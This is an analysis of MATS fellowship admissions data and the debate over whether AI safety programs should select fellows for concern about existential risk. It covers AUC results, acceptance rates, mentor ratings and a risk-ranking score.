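MATS also asked applicants how they had been involved in AI safety before and let them tick several kinds of activity, such as a course or a research program. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tests whether applicants who ticked more boxes were more likely to impress mentors.

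The test uses a measure called AUC ("area under the curve"). If one applicant is picked at random from those a stream ranked and another from those no stream ranked, the AUC is the probability that the ranked applicant ticked more boxes, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 would mean that the ranked applicant always ticked more, and 0.5 would be no better than chance.

The number of boxes ticked had an AUC of 0.525. Someone who always bet on the applicant who had ticked more boxes, and tossed a coin for ties, would win about 525 of every 1,000 bets. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.501 to 0.547, so the true value could be almost no better than chance. MATS reports an AUC of 0.82 for the Stage 2 score, but that score had already decided most of the places in Stage 3.

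An applicant's years of involvement did a little better, at 0.597, and a score for how they ranked AI risks reached 0.646. Years of involvement were available for only 1,235 people, partly because the analysis dropped long written answers.

The low AUC for boxes ticked means that MATS wasn't simply choosing the people who had taken part in the most activities. An applicant who had followed Ruth's whole sequence of reading group, course, bootcamp and remote project would have had little advantage from the number of activities alone. Experience in AI safety may still be useful, since one box might stand for a year at a research organization and three boxes for a few weekends.

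On the form, MATS also asked which courses and programs applicants had attended, which could have provided much better evidence about routes. But a software fault showed the questions about courses to applicants who ticked "research program", and the questions about research programs to those who ticked "structured course". Only the answers from applicants who ticked both boxes are reliable. Those applicants had probably been more involved than most, so studying them alone would give a misleading picture of newcomers.

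About a quarter of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up 46% of those ranked. Among people who reached Stage 3 for empirical work, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. The written summary plays down this gap, but returning applicants were still ranked at nearly twice the rate of first-time applicants.

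Nearly half of the successful applicants had heard of MATS by the time of an earlier cohort, so a referral question in 2026 would partly measure older advertising, making it harder to date a change in recruitment. Some may also have used the time between applications to find a better referee. A program could account for this by asking returning applicants when they first heard of it and reporting their answers separately.

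### An audit of 17 programs

MATS's figures are unusual because they include applicants it rejected. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited the results published by 17 training and talent programs, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, SPAR, LASR and ERA. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims about alumni, and only one gave a full cost per successful outcome. No program had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

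The audit covered outcomes, but the missing comparison also affects recruitment data. If a fifth of a program's participants come from the EA community, readers also need to know the community's share of applicants to tell whether the program favors effective altruists or just receives many applications from them. BlueDot published some acceptance rates by source for its March 2024 course, which makes that round more informative than most.

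In response to the audit, a MATS leader said that Coefficient Giving had studied the program's impact in detail but had never published the results. ML4Good responded by publishing an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application, and said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

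## The dispute over selecting fellows for concern about existential risk

MATS turns away many people who could do the research. Kidd once wrote that its rejected applicants included very proficient researchers and engineers, some with AI safety experience. A program with more capable applicants than places needs other selection criteria, and people in the field disagree about whether concern about existential risk should be one of them.

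### The 2023 policy

In May 2023 MATS wanted applicants who were strongly motivated to work on alignment, "particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk". Its demanding application was meant partly to deter people who just wanted a job in AI. One reader thought this was pointless, because anyone after money or status already knew to go into AI.

MATS agreed that it was unlikely to add to the hype, and said it would look for more applicants outside its network. But it would not relax its selection for people motivated by existential risk. Some of its mentors worked at leading AI companies, and an ambitious researcher who didn't care about the risk might apply just to work with them. MATS feared that such a person would start making AI more capable sooner than they otherwise could, and would take a place from someone who did care.

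MATS also worried that new donors and the public might fall for "AI safety" projects that only made AI easier to sell, and it didn't want to train the founders of such projects. It expected this problem to ease once the field had grown without losing its focus, and MATS could then be "less choosy with scholars".

By January 2026 MATS was asking for strong motivation to pursue a career in AI safety research, without the clause about catastrophic risk. It is stricter in its advice to applicants, where it still asks for people who are "genuinely committed".

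### Habryka's and Lermen's complaints

The argument resumed in late 2025 in the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd wanted the field to grow much faster and thought programs such as MATS could protect its quality by keeping their standards high. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, didn't think this would work. He argued that as a field gains money and status, more people want to join for other reasons, and they learn what evaluators look for. Evaluators can then learn less from test scores, references and stated motives.

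Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years. Habryka thought the typical participant had obviously become worse. By the end of a program, he wrote, "half of the people couldn't really tell you" why AI might be an existential risk. Recent participants might be better at machine learning than the early scholars, but he thought they contributed less to the field. Habryka didn't say how many fellows he had talked to, and Kidd said the claim didn't match his own experience.

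Simon Lermen, who attended MATS in summer 2023 (cohort 4.0) and summer 2025 (8.0), found Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true". Some people in the later cohort didn't seem worried about existential risk, or had apparently never thought about it. But Lermen wrote that most were very concerned. In a poll Lermen ran during the program, a significant minority seemed to have preordered Yudkowsky's new book on the subject.

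Lermen guessed that quality had fallen slightly between the two cohorts, although the earlier one also had more very weak participants. This is little evidence that concern declined, because Lermen recalled that people thoroughly convinced of the danger were exceptions in both cohorts. Another reader suggested that a decline could have happened without worse selection, because people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first cohorts, leaving fewer to apply later.

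Lermen proposed that MATS state its purpose more bluntly, and suggested that its website could say, "AI could kill literally everyone, let's try to do something!" This might put off people who wanted the fellowship on their résumé for a PhD application or a well-paid job. MATS currently opens its home page by inviting readers to advance their careers.

Lermen also suggested giving applicants a basic test, without access to the internet or a language model. They might have to explain why a system trained by reinforcement learning could come to seek power, or why something smarter than people would be dangerous. Lermen doubted that a one-hour course could replace the test and thought MATS might have to choose people who already understood the problem.

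The research plan fellows write during the program is already close to such a test, since MATS has asked them to explain in it how AI could cause serious harm. If half of them couldn't do this, the graders should have noticed. MATS could settle much of the argument by publishing the grades for that part of the plan.

### What mentors want

Kidd agreed that the program had changed. More of its mentors now care mainly about whether a fellow can do research, usually machine learning experiments, and he thinks this is good. Since mentors choose their own fellows, MATS affects the balance mostly by choosing the mentors.

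One defender of MATS argued that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can pursue, so they need people who can run the experiments. Research on current models also takes more engineering than it used to. The defender added that someone could build good software for alignment researchers without believing in existential risk.

A critic answered that a person who didn't care about the risk would take the best-paid job, which wouldn't be building tools for alignment. The defender pointed out that people also work out of curiosity or pride. The critic thought building more powerful AI would satisfy both more easily.

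The critic's argument applies better to fellows' later careers than to the fellowship itself. For 12 weeks, a mentor can give a useful task to an able engineer who is indifferent to existential risk, but nobody supervises what the engineer does next. The defender later conceded part of this point, saying that mentors are likely to think mainly about finishing the current project, so MATS might need to give more weight to what fellows will do in the long run.

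One MATS mentor instead looked for people who wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. The mentor had seen few projects with that aim at a recent MATS poster session and partly blamed incentives, because a finished project helps a fellow's career more than three months of thinking does.

Kidd estimated that about 2% of alumni work on making AI more capable at the leading companies. In a separate discussion in 2026, someone from MATS put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs at eight to one. If 75% to 80% of alumni work in safety, about 10% would work on capabilities. That figure is much less reassuring, though both could be right because Kidd's covers only the leading companies.

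How much this matters depends on how valuable a safety researcher is relative to a capabilities researcher. In 2023 MATS thought that one more typical scholar working on safety was worth five to ten more capabilities researchers. In 2026 the MATS commenter thought the figure was closer to 100. By that estimate, the occasional fellow who goes into capabilities does little to offset the program's contribution to safety, and the main drawback of admitting someone unconcerned is that they take another applicant's place. Habryka would probably reject this calculation, because he thinks safety jobs at the leading companies have led many people to understate the danger.

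Choosing people who say they care about existential risk doesn't guarantee a good result either. A commenter who had helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled one participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end of their conversations. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

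### Falling acceptance rates

Kidd also pointed out that MATS had become much harder to get into. The table adds other rounds to the two he mentioned.

| Round | Acceptance rate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 | 33% | Kidd's figure for the first round with open applications |
| Summer 2023 | 15% | 461 applicants |
| Winter 2023-24 | 15% | 429 applicants |
| Summer 2025 | 4.3% | Everyone who applied to the first stage |
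| Summer 2025 | About 7% | Applicants who completed every stage |
| Summer 2026 | 5.7% | Offers to 2,203 applicants |

MATS's acceptance rate appears to have fallen from 7% in summer 2025 to 5.7% in 2026. MATS counted 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025, and 7% of those is about 100, close to the size of that cohort. The 2026 figure also appears to use completed applications, so 7% is a fairer comparison than the 4.3% that makes admission look easier in 2026.

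Citing a lower acceptance rate doesn't answer a complaint about motives. Suppose a program has 60 applicants for 20 places, and half of the applicants worry about existential risk. It chooses the best programmers, and worried applicants program as well as the others, so about ten of the 20 fellows are worried. A few years later, it has 2,000 applicants for 100 places, but only a quarter of the applicants are worried. Its acceptance rate has fallen from 33% to 5%. It still chooses the best programmers, so the share of fellows who are worried has fallen from about half to about a quarter.

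Habryka similarly said that he would expect a falling rate if more people were trying to get in for the wrong reasons. Kidd replied that he hadn't meant the rate to refute the complaint by itself.

As further evidence, Kidd said that mentors' ratings of fellows had consistently increased. *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, part of the 2026 admissions analysis, gives the averages MATS calculated on a ten-point scale: 7.20 for summer 2024, 7.34 for the next winter and 7.16 for summer 2025, the latest cohort when Kidd was writing. The average for the following winter was 7.52. These figures show neither a steady rise nor a decline, and they start too late to test Lermen's comparison with summer 2023.

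Mentors rate fellows' research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings in each cohort. Mentors who thought well of a fellow's research tended to give high marks for everything else, so a gifted experimenter with little interest in existential risk could get a good mark for commitment. The ratings may therefore not reveal whether fellows' concern fell as their skill rose.

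Grades for research plans follow mentors' ratings much less closely. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between the two was 0.23 for cohort 7.0, 0.11 for 8.0 and 0.06 for 9.0, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Explaining how a project reduces risk may be a different ability from carrying it out. Each comparison included fewer than 100 fellows, so the weak relation could also be noise.

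### The risk-ranking score

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that reviewers were already scoring applicants' "AI safety motivation" for cohort 8.0, the one Lermen criticized. For summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. The table uses MATS's figures and divides the applicants into fifths by score.

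| Applicants | Average score | Invited to a test or interview | Ranked by at least one stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% |

Mentors ranked applicants in the highest-scoring fifth at about four times the rate of those in the lowest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that MATS chooses people regardless of their views on risk. But the table implies that about 40 of the 189 ranked applicants came from the lowest two fifths, so a low score didn't rule anyone out.

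Part of the gap arose before mentors saw the applications. Low scorers were less likely to reach Stage 3, perhaps because they also had weaker research skills. The written summary attributes most of the gap to these earlier stages, but the figures suggest a smaller share. The score's AUC was 0.646 among all applicants and 0.612 among those who reached Stage 3 for empirical work, so about three-quarters of its advantage over chance (0.5) remained.

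Mentors might still have been responding to skill. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tested whether adding the risk-ranking score improved predictions based on the skills score. Adding it raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from -0.006 to 0.062. Applicants' views on risk may therefore have had a small independent effect or no effect.

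Applicants could also have given the expected order without believing in it, by working it out from MATS's website or by asking a former fellow or a language model. More of them will do so if they learn that the score counts, which is the problem Habryka described. Lermen's test would rule out help during the exam, but applicants could still memorize good answers beforehand.

Even an honest answer shows only agreement with the reference order, not concern about the risks. If that order puts losing control of AI first, a biologist who worries a lot about AI-designed pandemics might rank those first and score lower than a programmer who picks the expected order and gives the risks no further thought.

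MATS recommended keeping the score for the next round but not trusting it blindly. Chris Ackerman had argued in an internal memo for filtering more aggressively for commitment to AI safety, which outsiders also wanted.

The score can't test Habryka's claim directly, because his claim was about whether fellows understood the argument, and a fellow could explain it perfectly and still think it was wrong. MATS could interview a random sample of fellows at the end of the program and ask them to explain the argument, then to say whether they believe it. The interviewers should have no say in who gets an extension, so that fellows have less reason to give the answer they think MATS wants.

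### Concern about risk without effective altruism

Neither the risk-ranking score nor Lermen's test measures whether an applicant is an effective altruist, and people's views of effective altruism don't determine which side of the dispute they take. Kidd, who used to run a university effective altruism group, defends mentors who choose fellows mainly for research ability. Habryka, who wants fellows to care deeply about existential risk, has criticized Open Philanthropy's community building for showing a poor strategic understanding of AI. He also regrets that the Centre for Effective Altruism has gone many years without a leader with research experience.

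A stricter rule could still favor effective altruists. A member of an EA group may have heard the case for AI risk many times, while a physicist who discovered the subject last month would have to catch up before taking Lermen's test. The physicist could do that by reading Yudkowsky's book or taking a BlueDot course, without joining the movement. MATS could measure effective altruists' advantage by asking applicants whether they had ever taken part in an EA group, then comparing the risk-ranking scores of those who had and those who hadn't.
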